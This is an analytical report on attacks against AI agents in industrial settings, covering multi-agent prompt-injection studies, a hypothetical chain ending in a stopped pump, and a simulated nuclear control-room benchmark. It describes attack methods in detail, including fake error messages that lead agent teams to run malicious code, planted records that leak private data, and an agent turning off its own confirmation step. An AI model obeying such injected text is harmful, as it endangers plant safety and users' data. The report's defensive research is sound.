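As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of physical damage from a hijacked AI controller. The nearest real incident began in January 2026, when intruders broke into the office network of a water utility. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, they had Claude explore the network, and it identified a server that linked the office systems to the plant's OT, although nobody had told it anything about industrial equipment. SecurityWeek reports that the attempt to get into the OT failed. The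 intruders used Claude as their own tool and did not take over an AI system belonging to the utility.

Laboratory work has come closer to physical effects. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports on tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models, again acting as the attackers, achieved every objective in eight scenarios and moved real equipment in an isolated laboratory. According to gHale (2026), in *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words*, computer scientists at Binghamton University showed that trigger words hidden in a language model could make a robot depart from its task and act dangerously. That attack requires tampering with the model, whereas the pump demonstration used an unaltered one.

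The lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence of safety. Agents with permission to change plant settings are probably still rare. A hijacked agent would also leave a valid command from an authorised account in the log, which investigators might blame on operator error or a malfunction. Criminals are meanwhile developing tools for indirect prompt injection, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

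### Testing the remedies

The blogger's first recommendation was to give agents read-only access by default. This would have stopped both demonstrations, provided something other than the model enforced it. The November agent already had an instruction to prefer read-only commands, but all six models still wrote to the mock-up. After that experiment, the blogger advised removing the connector's write tools (there are two in Vogler's software) and also setting the SCADA system to refuse writes.

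Read-only access also removes the main benefit of an AI controller, which is that it can adjust a process itself. Even with read-only access, a hidden instruction can distort what the agent tells an operator, who may then make the wrong change by hand.

Another option is to handle documents and plant control in separate sessions. Injected text can persist in an agent's context and affect later steps, a problem that *AgentSys* (2026) treats as central to these attacks. If the session that reads email has no plant tools, the assistant cannot carry out a hidden command to start a pump in that session. An engineer could still ask the same assistant about a tank level in a new session that doesn't include the email.

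The separation fails if text crosses from one session to the other. The instruction can cross in a summary that an engineer pastes into the control session, in a shared memory, or in a message between agents. Willison describes a demonstration by Håkon Måløy in which Microsoft's Copilot copied hidden instructions from a source document into the one it was drafting, where they could affect the next person's work. The control session may also read text that outsiders can influence, such as a contractor's maintenance notes. Kashyap and colleagues judge that separating privileges offers stronger guarantees than training a model to resist such instructions, but note that it usually requires developers to rebuild the agent.

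The blogger also recommended requiring explicit confirmation for every action. This seems well suited to the pump case, since an engineer who asks for a summary and gets a request to start a pump has an obvious reason to refuse. But people stop reading such requests, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic found that users of its coding tool approved 97% of them. Most were probably harmless, but 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for the commands that a computer runs directly.

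Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Automatic review blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic review. A control-room operator who sees three requests in a shift may be far more attentive. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that asking people to approve every action makes them less likely to refuse a dangerous one.

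Fewer, more informative approval requests may work better. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. In a plant, one request could describe the whole proposed change and its expected physical effect, while reading a value would need no approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

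The agent must also be unable to disable the confirmation step. Kashyap and colleagues cite a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, where instructions in a file led the agent to switch off its confirmation setting and then run the attacker's command. Their own defence runs inside the operating system, where it monitors the agent's actions and the agent can do little to disable it. In tests with four models, it stopped 61% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model. However, it checks whether an action fits the user's task and has no information about the state of a plant. A safety gate with fixed rules about the process could block the pump from starting at the wrong stage of production, even if the engineer requested it.

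## Agents that accept instructions from other agents

In May 2026 ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies described how an attacker might exploit a purchasing agent that other software trusts. In their invented scenario, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments. The agent complies, which triggers no alerts because it has permission to do both.

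In a plant, work orders or setpoints could take the place of the payments. The 2025 pump demonstration relied on one assistant that could both read documents and write to the control system. An operator can give these jobs to separate agents, but the agent that controls equipment may still act on messages from the one that reads documents.

### How trust spreads along a chain

If a planner acts on a scheduling tool's messages, and a work-order agent acts on the planner's, the scheduling tool can influence the work-order agent even if nobody decided that it should. This is called transitive trust. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents lower in a hierarchy carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently. An attacker does not need access to the channels between agents, because a compromised agent relays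 the attack in its ordinary messages. In one experiment the survey describes, a single doctored image planted in one agent spread to more than a million others.

Long chains also make stale approvals more likely, because longer tasks leave more time for the circumstances behind an approval to change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that withdrawing a permission mid-task must interrupt the agents already at work. It also warns of "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after their supervisor is shut down. In a plant, switching off a planner would not necessarily cancel the jobs it had already handed out.

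As an instruction passes between agents, the record of its origin tends to disappear. Each agent summarises or rewrites what it received, so the last one may receive only a clear instruction from a familiar agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem, in which the final action carries valid credentials but is no longer tied to what a person originally authorised. ASD's ACSC points out that fragmented logs also make it hard for investigators to work out which agent caused a mistake when several contributed to it.

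### The authority a component can reach

A list of a component's own permissions can badly understate what an attacker gains by compromising it. A better measure is its reachable authority, the union of its own permissions and those of every component that will act on its messages. If P(x) is the set of actions that component x may take, the reachable authority of component c is

R(c) = P(c) ∪ P(d₁) ∪ P(d₂) ∪ … ∪ P(dₙ)

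where d₁ to dₙ are all the components that will act on c's messages, either directly or because another component passes them on.

In the purchasing scenario, P for the compromised tool is small, but R includes every payment the agent can approve. R can also grow without any change in permissions. Connecting a planner to a work-order agent enlarges the reachable authority of everything that sends input to the planner, and reviewers who check one component at a time will miss this.

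The formula gives a worst case, since some recipients will refuse a request or carry out only part of it. Designers can also reduce R. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes judging each request by the chain of delegation behind it. Under this rule, an agent that works for both a warehouse clerk and a shift engineer could not use the engineer's permissions to carry out the clerk's request.

### A delivery note that stops a pump

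An invented chemical plant shows how this could reach equipment. The plant has two cooling-water pumps, A and B, and either can cool the reactor alone. A delivery-scheduling tool can only book lorries. A planner arranges the week's maintenance, and a work-order agent turns the planned jobs into orders. The work-order agent is also allowed to tell the control system to isolate a pump, which means stopping it and closing the valves on either side.

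An attacker breaks into the delivery tool and adds a note to a real shipment of spare parts. According to the note, the supplier's technician will fit a new seal to pump A at ten on Tuesday, so the pump must be isolated by then.

| Component | What it checks | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The note came from the plant's own delivery tool, and Tuesday morning is free | Adds the job to the plan |
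| Work-order agent, on Monday | The planner may request maintenance, and pump B is available | Approves the isolation of pump A |
| Control system, on Tuesday | The command has valid credentials, and the work-order agent may isolate pumps | Stops pump A |

Pump B fails on Monday night, so the reactor loses its cooling on Tuesday morning. Every check returns the correct result for what it tests, but no component checks whether a delivery tool should be able to have a pump isolated, and the control system relies on an approval that is out of date by then.

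*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) sets out a rule that would stop the chain. An action may proceed only if the original requester was entitled to cause it. "Cause" is broader than "perform". A shopper cannot move money between banks, but may cause a payment service to do so. Similarly, a shift engineer with no direct access to the valves may be entitled to have a pump isolated. The delivery tool is entitled only to change delivery slots. If the job carries the original requester's name, the work-order agent can refuse it on Monday. If the planner substitutes its own name, the job passes the check even though the delivery tool was not entitled to cause it.

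The rule would not have helped if a real engineer had requested the same isolation on Monday, because the engineer is entitled to request it and pump B would still have failed overnight. A safety gate that checks pump B immediately before stopping pump A would cover that case.

An attacker could also avoid naming a pump. The delivery tool could falsely report that the seals have arrived early, leading the planner to decide by itself to bring the work forward. Under the paper's definition, a deputy is confused only if the request designates the target, so the planner would probably count as the origin of this job. Because the attacker supplied false data rather than a false request, someone has to check whether the seals are in the storeroom.

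### Teams that run code their members would refuse

Several experiments have measured how real agents handle such requests. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks on teams of agents built with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In a typical test, a user asks the team to read a file or web page. Its content is a fake error message saying that the team can open it only by running it as a program. The agent that reads it reports the error, and the orchestrator tries to get around the error by sending the job to an agent that can run code.

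In trials with a malicious web page, the attacker's code ran 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the set-up. These figures are averages over GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, except that CrewAI's cover only the OpenAI models because it didn't work with the others. In one AutoGen set-up with GPT-4o mini, the code ran every time. The averages are approximate, because the paper's per-model figures for AutoGen imply somewhat higher averages, of 67% to 77%.

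GPT-4o never complied when a user asked it directly to run the harmful code, but GPT-4o teams ran the code in 58% to 90% of web trials when the request arrived through the team. Standard prompt injections almost never worked on these teams. The false error worked because the agent that read it only had to report a problem, not do anything harmful, and the orchestrator trusted the report. Triedman and colleagues describe the agents as confused deputies that turn the attacker's request into output other agents trust.

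One agent's caution did not protect the system either. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but then reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the code to run. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some instead and another agent executed it. A refusal therefore works as a safeguard only if the rest of the system cannot bypass it.

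### Requests from a peer

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model treats the same malicious command differently when another agent sends it. They gave 18 models, current in July 2025, access to a computer's command line and tried three ways of making them install malware.

| How the command arrived | Vulnerable models |
|---|---|
| In the user's own message | 17 of 18 |
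| Hidden in a document the agent looked up | 15 of 18 |
| From another agent that had read the document | 18 of 18 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3 both resisted the hidden document, and Llama 4 resisted the user's message as well. But all three ran the command when a peer agent passed it on. Each time, the user still received a correct answer to the original question, so nothing looked wrong.

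The researchers tried six versions of the attack up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded, so the result could be 18 out of 18 even if some attempts failed. However, the most effective version succeeded against all 18 models in the peer test.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents, but their set-up allows another explanation. The first agent passed on the command without the manipulative text from the document, so the second agent had fewer signs that the command was malicious. The second agent's only job was also to carry out the first agent's instructions. Trust in other agents and the loss of information about where the command came from may both have contributed, and in a real plant they would usually occur together.

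A further test suggests that giving agents narrower tools is a practical defence. The researchers gave three of the models a tool that could only check whether another computer was reachable. When the malicious request came from a peer, all three picked out the computer's address, ignored the rest and did no harm. The attack worked again when the researchers replaced that tool with a file-search tool that could also start other programs. A work-order agent would be safer with a tool that accepts only a pump number from a fixed list than with one that accepts any command, though the agent could still use the narrower tool to stop the wrong pump.

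### One planted record, three agents

Both of those experiments gave agents free use of a computer, which a careful company might not do. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a better-protected system, in which a user talks to an orchestrator that can call on a database agent and an agent that sends email. The database agent can read private staff records only when the user has the right to see them.

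The attacker has no such right but can add an entry to the public part of the database, for example by submitting a complaint that the company files automatically. When a user with full access later asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in, the database agent reads the planted text and fetches the private records. It passes them to the orchestrator with an instruction to send them out, and the email agent does so. Every agent stays within its permissions, and the attacker uses the access of the user who asked the question.

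The researchers ran this attack 3,000 times on each of five models. They also tried a variant without the email agent, in which the planted text was an instruction to copy the private records into the public part of the database. The figures below are the approximate number of ordinary questions per leak, for databases of three sizes, when the attacker did not know how the database was organised.

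| Model | Leak by email, full team | Copy to public data, database agent alone | Copy to public data, with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7 to 9 | 12 to 42 | 8 to 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 to 20 | 23 to 39 | 24 to 62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 to 56 | 167 to 250 | 42 to 63 |
| o4-mini | No leaks | 250, or no leaks | 225 to 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks | 78 to 500 |

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt to leak records by email and often flagged the planted text as suspicious. It also resisted the copying attack when it worked alone, but not when an orchestrator was placed between it and the user. Adding an orchestrator also made GPT-4.1 easier to attack, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly harder to attack. Tests on a single agent therefore don't reliably predict how a team of agents will behave. The largest numbers in the table are uncertain, because a figure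 of 500 is based on about one success.

When Claude Sonnet 4 acted as orchestrator and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, data leaked about once every 6 to 16 questions. According to Naik and colleagues, the weaker model paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose. The orchestrator could have recognised the original wording as an attack but never saw it. A plant that uses its most capable model as orchestrator and cheaper models for the other agents could have the same problem.

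As with repeated prompt injections, even a low success rate produces regular leaks over many attempts. If 100 employees each ask one question a day, a leak once in 500 questions means about one leak every five days. The experiment involved no physical equipment, so it supports only the first half of the pump example, in which a planted record causes a more privileged agent to act.

### Robots in a simulated kitchen

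*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, August 2026) followed an attack through to simulated physical actions. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to direct one, two or three robots in a virtual kitchen on jobs such as putting food in the fridge. Over 252 runs, they planted instructions either in the task or in what a robot observed, as though it had read a sign on the wall. They added the sign's text directly to the robot's data instead of having a camera read it, so the sign attacks probably succeeded more often than they would in a real kitchen.

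One malicious instruction was to break a mug and an egg, and another was to put a knife in the microwave and close the door. One robot at least partly achieved the attacker's goal in 54 of 80 runs, and in ten of those it also finished its assigned task. For the four-step knife instruction, the robot completed 15% of the steps on average when the instruction was on a sign, compared with 45% when it was in the task.

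In one set of 20 runs, the robot needed the mug for its job, but in 19 of them it broke the mug before using it, which made the job impossible to finish. The simulator did not model fire or injury, so the danger of a knife in a microwave is an inference from the robot's actions.

In a test with two robots, Alice and Bob, the researchers showed the sign only to Alice, and Bob carried out part of the attack in all five runs. When only Bob saw the sign, Alice never took part in the attack. This happened because the software sent both robots' observations to the model in a single request, always with Alice's first, and the model chose an action for each robot in turn. By the time it chose Bob's action, it had already read Alice's sign.

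A single model was choosing for both robots, so this differs from one agent obeying another's message, but it creates a similar problem for investigators. When Alice saw the sign, Bob performed an average of 2.0 harmful actions per run, compared with 0.6 for Alice. Someone reviewing the robots' movements would suspect Bob, although the planted text had entered through Alice.

The researchers then gave each robot a separate request to the model. The share of runs in which Bob joined the attack fell from 60% to 0%, although Alice still followed the sign. These percentages are rough because each condition had only five runs. The 60% came from repeating the two-robot test that had earlier given 100%.

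Even with this separation, the robots shared a planner, which put harmful jobs on Bob's list in three of the five runs. Bob ignored them because they conflicted with its original task, which it still had access to. This resembles the check on the original requester in the pump example, except that here it depended on the model's usual behavior and nothing enforced it.

A later version of the attack got around that habit by presenting the egg as a threat to the food Bob was moving. The false warning entered the robots' shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's stated reasons in four. In one run, Bob broke the egg after finishing its own job, when it had no task left to compare the warning with. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest ending a robot's session as soon as its task is complete.

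### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were already ageing when Triedman and colleagues published, and the strongest models in the peer-agent and OMNI-LEAK tests date from mid-2025. The robot study is recent, but it used GPT-4o mini because that model was cheap and still available. Newer models resist ordinary prompt injection much better, so attacks would probably succeed less often against a team of agents built on the best models of late 2026 than they did in the 2025 tests.

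AI agents still tend to trust other agents. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight orchestrators, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on software tasks. Each orchestrator could call on four agents, one of which had a risky goal. When another agent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky agent's answer in 72% of cases on average. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about half of cases and Kimi K3 in 92%.

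These cases made up only a few percent of the 27,826 runs, and they did not always end in harm. Kimi K3 had the lowest score for final damage despite its high rate. The figures are therefore a better measure of how orchestrators weigh conflicting advice than of how likely accidents are. The tasks and attacks also differ from those of 2025, so the results cannot show how much the risk has fallen.

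The orchestrators relied heavily on each agent's label, which could show its model family and which the researchers could change without changing the agent. Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often an orchestrator obtained the risky agent's answer. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four agents, a safer answer was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%. Asking several agents to approve an action, as ASD's ACSC recommends when the stakes are moderate, may therefore achieve little if one of them can still override the others. Of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently.

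### What a signature proves

Engineers can already stop false labels by giving each agent its own secret key to sign its messages. A recipient can then confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. If each message also carries a time or serial number, the recipient can detect old messages that an attacker sends again.

Message signatures would not have stopped the other attacks on teams of agents. The false error, the malware command and the request to email staff records all came from the agents that appeared to have sent them, so those agents would have signed them correctly. In the kitchen, the first robot did not send the second any message that it could have signed.

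*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a prototype that signs each request between agents and separately carries a record of the authority behind it. The prototype rejected 14 of the 15 kinds of attack tested. The remaining test showed that it did not force an agent to pass on less authority than it had received, so an agent asked to do a small job could receive far more authority than the job needed.

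The researchers also found that a legitimate agent in the middle of the chain could rewrite the record of authority and make the new version look valid. Agents created and checked the record with the same shared key, so any agent that could check it could also forge it. If the original requester signs the record with a key that nobody else holds, later agents can read it but cannot change it without detection. The origin check in the pump example needs such a record, because otherwise a corrupted planner could write in an engineer's name.

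Several recent proposals combine signatures with limits on what agents may pass on. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would require the authority at every step to be traceable to a person who granted it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that the early proposals agree on keeping the whole chain of delegation, narrowing permissions at each step, tying them to one task and leaving evidence for auditors. It cautions that this view comes from a small number of sources. Tracing authority to a person would expose the delivery tool, since nobody ever allowed it to isolate pumps. It would not have protected the organisation in the purchasing scenario, where someone had given the agent too much power, but narrower permissions would have helped.

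ASD's ACSC also recommends that agents prove they are running unmodified code. This check would detect an agent whose software an attacker had replaced, but not one compromised by prompt injection, which changes only the text the model reads.

The hardest case is a compromised agent that is authorized to make the request. Suppose the shift engineer's AI assistant reads a malicious email and, as a result, asks for pump A to be isolated. The request has a valid signature and a complete chain of authorization back to the engineer, who has the right to give the order. The only remaining protection is a safety gate that checks whether pump B is running.

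## AI operators in a simulated nuclear control room, 2026

Nuclear control rooms divide authority among several people, partly so that one can question another's order. In June 2026, researchers from the company AIM Intelligence and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute published *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents in similar roles would resist deception. They put five agents in charge of a simulated nuclear plant while another AI model sent them misleading messages. The agents lost a critical safety function in 9% to 38% of attack sessions, depending on the model and the test.

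### The crew and the attacker

In each run, one AI model plays all five roles. The senior reactor operator has final command. The reactor operator runs the circuit that carries heat away from the core, and the turbine operator runs the steam side. A field operator can take only minor actions, and a safety advisor reviews the others' decisions.

The attacker cannot write to the crew's internal message system or touch the plant directly. Its messages enter through four channels.

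| Channel | What the attacker pretends to be or controls |
|---|---|
| Outsider | A regulator, a member of the public or someone requesting work |
| Insider | A manager or a maintenance employee |
| Supplier | A vendor that sends advisories or draft changes to procedures |
| Auxiliary agent | Another AI agent whose output the crew may consult |

A session lasts up to ten turns. After each turn, the attacker receives a short summary of which agents reacted, whether a defence blocked the message and whether any safety function was disturbed. It can then adapt its next message. The attacks fall into four families: impersonating an authority, claiming urgency, building trust gradually, and trying to extract the agents' hidden instructions.

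### Who may approve what

A fixed rule, not the agents, determines how much approval an action needs. It assigns each action to a class based on the type of action, the importance of the equipment and the state of the plant. For example, a major adjustment to safety equipment needs a higher level of approval once the plant is in an abnormal state. The rule always blocks attempts to disable a safety system.

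Minor actions take effect immediately. Larger ones need approval from a console that stands in for a human supervisor but follows fixed rules. The setup can therefore test whether the agents ask for approval properly, but not whether a person would have noticed the deception.

Because the rule does not depend on wording, an attacker cannot make a major action count as minor by calling it routine. But the rule cannot check whether the reason given for an action is true. A successful attack would therefore probably have to use actions the rules permit, or keep the crew from acting when it needs to.

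### Critical safety functions

A critical safety function is something a nuclear plant must keep doing to hold its radioactive material in place. *Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985), a document about a plant in Alabama, derives these functions from three physical barriers: the fuel and its metal cladding, the walls of the reactor's cooling system, and the containment building. It lists six functions in order of priority:

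1. keeping the chain reaction stopped
2. cooling the core
3. keeping somewhere for the heat to go
4. keeping the cooling system intact
5. keeping the containment intact
6. keeping the right amount of coolant

The list applies to emergencies in which the reactor should be shut down. The benchmark uses a similar list for all conditions, but replaces the amount of coolant with control of radioactivity. At every time step, its simulator recalculates whether each function is intact, degraded or lost, and it ends the session as soon as one is lost.

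At Farley, operators answer a short series of yes-or-no questions about plant readings for each function, and the answers lead to a colour that shows the function's state. Red means that the function is in jeopardy and directs the operator to a procedure for restoring it. The benchmark stops at about the point where a real crew would begin its most urgent work.

### Scoring the plant instead of the words

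Many safety tests use a second AI model to judge whether the first one wrote something harmful. In a control room, this method could report harm when an agent agrees to a dangerous request but never sends the command, and miss harm when an agent refuses every request but the crew overlooks an alarm and the core loses cooling. Lee and colleagues count only the second case as harm. They use an AI judge to find the turn at which a crew went wrong, but its findings do not affect the main score.

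The state of the plant does not show why a function was lost. Half of the test conditions include a small coolant leak, which degrades the plant independently of the attacker. AI operators also make mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* describes tests of a 26-step procedure for shutting down and restarting a simulated reactor. Over 100 trials of each design, the overall completion rate was 66% for a single agent and 78% for a three-level team.

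Lee and colleagues treat unprovoked errors as a separate category, but they give no loss rate for sessions without an attacker. It is therefore unclear how many losses the messages caused, particularly in the leak scenario.

### New attacks on two models

The first experiment tested GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The attacking model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote new messages for each. The researchers varied whether the plant had a leak, whether ten optional guardrails were on, and whether the crew included the safety advisor. They ran about 72 sessions per model in each of the eight conditions, for a total of 574 valid sessions per model.

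| Plant at the start | Guardrails | Advisor | GPT-5.4 mini: function lost | Claude Haiku 4.5: function lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Off | No | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Steady | Off | Yes | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Steady | On | No | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Steady | On | Yes | 1.4% | 43.1% |
| Leak | Off | No | 23.6% | 40.8% |
| Leak | Off | Yes | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Leak | On | No | 29.2% | 44.4% |
| Leak | On | Yes | 29.2% | 33.3% |
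| All conditions | | | 23.7% | 37.5% |

The leak raised GPT-5.4 mini's average loss rate from about 17% to 31%, but barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's, which went from 37% to 38%. The steady-state sessions give better evidence that the messages did harm, because the simulator introduces no fault of its own in them.

Impersonating an authority was the most effective family of attack, with losses in 38% of sessions for GPT-5.4 mini and 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gradual escalation came next, at 29% and 50%. Attempts to extract hidden instructions led to losses in about 10% of sessions for each model.

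### What the defences changed

The guardrails include a check on who sent a message, a requirement to cite a procedure, a limit on how many messages one sender can submit, and a requirement that a second agent agree to important actions. Turning them all on reduced GPT-5.4 mini's average loss rate from 27.1% to 20.2%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rose slightly, from 36.4% to 38.5%.

The advisor made the largest difference when the plant was steady and the guardrails were on. Adding it reduced GPT-5.4 mini's losses from 15 sessions in 72 to one, but increased Claude Haiku 4.5's from 24 to 31. Judging by the logs, this may be because Claude Haiku 4.5, as advisor, approved many requests from false authorities that GPT-5.4 mini rejected. Lee and colleagues conclude that the same defence can protect one model and harm another.

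The evidence of protection is stronger than the evidence of harm. With 72 sessions, a loss rate of one-third has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the rise from 24 to 31 losses could easily be chance, but the fall from 15 to one is unlikely to be. Adding the advisor lowered each model's loss rate by about three percentage points on average across its four comparisons. The largest increase was for GPT-5.4 mini, from 23.6% to 40.3% in the leak scenario without guardrails, though one result like this among eight comparisons could also be chance.

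### The same attacks on four models

The researchers then replayed 149 recorded attacks word for word against four models, so that chance differences in the attacker's messages would not affect the comparison.

| Model | Sessions with a lost function | Rate | Sessions in which only this model failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 |
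| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 mini against new attacks but slightly better in the replay. Neither test shows which is safer. Only five sessions separated first and last place in the replay, and the attacker wrote some of the messages against one model, which may have put that model at a disadvantage.

The lower rates do not show that the crews became safer either, because recorded messages cannot adapt to a new crew's replies. The researchers also dropped sessions with fewer than three attacker turns. Almost all losses happened within the first three turns, so the replay may have excluded some of the quickest successful attacks.

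In the replay, 50 attacks defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues describe the models' failures as barely overlapping and suggest that a panel of different models could take advantage of this. If every model had to approve an action, the panel would in principle have stopped all 50 attacks. They present this as an upper limit on what a panel could achieve.

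However, four models with unrelated failures would produce much the same pattern. At the observed rates, the expected number of attacks that defeat all four is

149 × (13/149) × (17/149) × (17/149) × (18/149) ≈ 0.02

so a result of zero is unsurprising. Chance would also produce about 55 attacks that defeat at least one model and nine that defeat two or more. The actual numbers were 50 and 13, which suggests, if anything, slightly more overlap than chance. The researchers did not replay the attacks against the same model twice, so some of the apparent diversity between models may be variation that a single model would show from one run to the next.

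A panel that can only veto could also delay an emergency response. When coolant is leaking, the crew has to act, and one mistaken or deceived panel member could hold them back.

All four models are small and inexpensive. Larger models might do much better, but the published results do not include any.

### From a message to a lost function

Lee and colleagues do not trace any run from the first false message to the lost function, although their software logs every step. They plan to release the recorded attacks, but the Hugging Face page for *NRT-Bench* had no linked dataset in July 2026. The leak scenario at least shows where a message could change the outcome.

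The leak starts at step 30 and sets off alarms for falling coolant level and pressure. By about step 80, the cooling system's integrity is degraded. The crew should open the emergency procedure, authorise pumps to inject water into the cooling system, and isolate the leak. A false message during this period could lead the reactor operator to propose the wrong action or to wait. The senior operator and the advisor might then correct the mistake, or accept it because they believe the same message. If they accept it and the approval rules permit the action, the simulator applies the action and recalculates the plant's state.

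The logs of Claude Haiku 4.5's advisor show that the review step can fail, but not how often one agent's mistake misled the others through transitive trust or how often several agents were fooled separately.

### Five roles and one model

A second reviewer is useful mainly when it is right and the first is wrong. Suppose two reviewers each miss a dangerous request 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the second reviewer adds nothing, and both miss it 20% of the time.

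*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measured this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. AI models read a record of the opening rounds and inferred which of two hint conventions each player was using. The table covers players who had received at least one hint.

| Three copies of one model | One copy wrong | All three wrong, if errors were independent | All three wrong, as measured |
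|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32% | 3.4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0.15% | 9% |

Opus 5.5 was much more accurate, but when one copy made a mistake, the others nearly always did too. Three copies were equivalent to only 1.1 independent readers. In teams of three different Claude models, all three failed together less often, in 7.5% of cases, even though they were less accurate on average. A card game is very different from a control room, and the copies had identical instructions, while the benchmark's agents have different jobs. Different jobs may help, as GPT-5.4 mini's advisor seems to have done, but they do not remove blind spots built into the model.

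Buying models from another developer only partly reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or underlying design, but also when they are individually accurate. Conversation between agents can add to the problem. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), agents that debated or passed answers along a chain often succeeded and failed together more than agents that worked separately, although the effect depended on the task. The agents in the benchmark's crew also share messages throughout a session.

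A shared source of information sets a limit that no choice of model can remove. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives it for agents that estimate a quantity from the same evidence. Let σ² be the variance of the error in the evidence, ν² the variance of each agent's own reading error, and γ the correlation between different agents' reading errors. The overall correlation between two agents' errors is then

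ρ = (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²)

and m agents are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. If σ² and ν² are equal and the agents' reading errors are unrelated, ρ is 0.5 and five agents are worth about 1.7. Even an unlimited number would be worth only two. If the reading errors have a correlation of 0.5, as they might for copies of one model, five agents are worth 1.25. Using different models lowers γ, but only another source of evidence helps with σ².

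*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes rechecking the same source from consulting an independent one before an agent acts. Someone who sees only the agents' reports cannot tell whether five matching reports come from five observations or one. Plausible falsehoods are also harder to catch than obvious faults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. An attacker could exploit this weakness by feeding false data to both an agent and its safety check.

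### The two-person rule

The two-person rule requires two authorised people for especially critical actions, so that one person who is malicious, mistaken or deceived cannot take them alone. At US Minuteman missile sites, each member of a launch crew can open only one of the two locks on the safe that holds the authentication codes. The launch controls have two key switches, too far apart for one person to turn both at once.

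Nuclear facilities use related methods for routine work. A US Department of Energy standard, DOE (1993), defines concurrent dual verification as a check in which a second person independently observes or confirms an operation. In a stricter method, independent verification, the second person checks the equipment at a different time, and neither person can see the other at work. This keeps the first person's answer from influencing the second's. When a wrong step could shut down critical equipment, both people identify the component and agree on the action before anyone touches it.

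Two AI roles built on one model formally satisfy the two-person rule but provide little of its protection. Although they have separate names and permissions, a message that persuades one may well persuade the other. The benchmark's results cannot show how much its own two-agent check helped, because the researchers turned all ten guardrails on or off together.

Human pairs are not fully independent either, because they often have the same training, follow the same procedures and read the same instruments. Beaumaster and Schrater found that pairs of forecasters who could see each other's predictions were wrong together 15% more often than pairs on different teams. Pairs with the same training shared no more errors than pairs with different training. If that result carries over to control rooms, a shared source of information is a bigger problem than shared training. Plants have also broken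 their own staffing rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes several occasions between 1992 and 1994 when control rooms had too few licensed operators.

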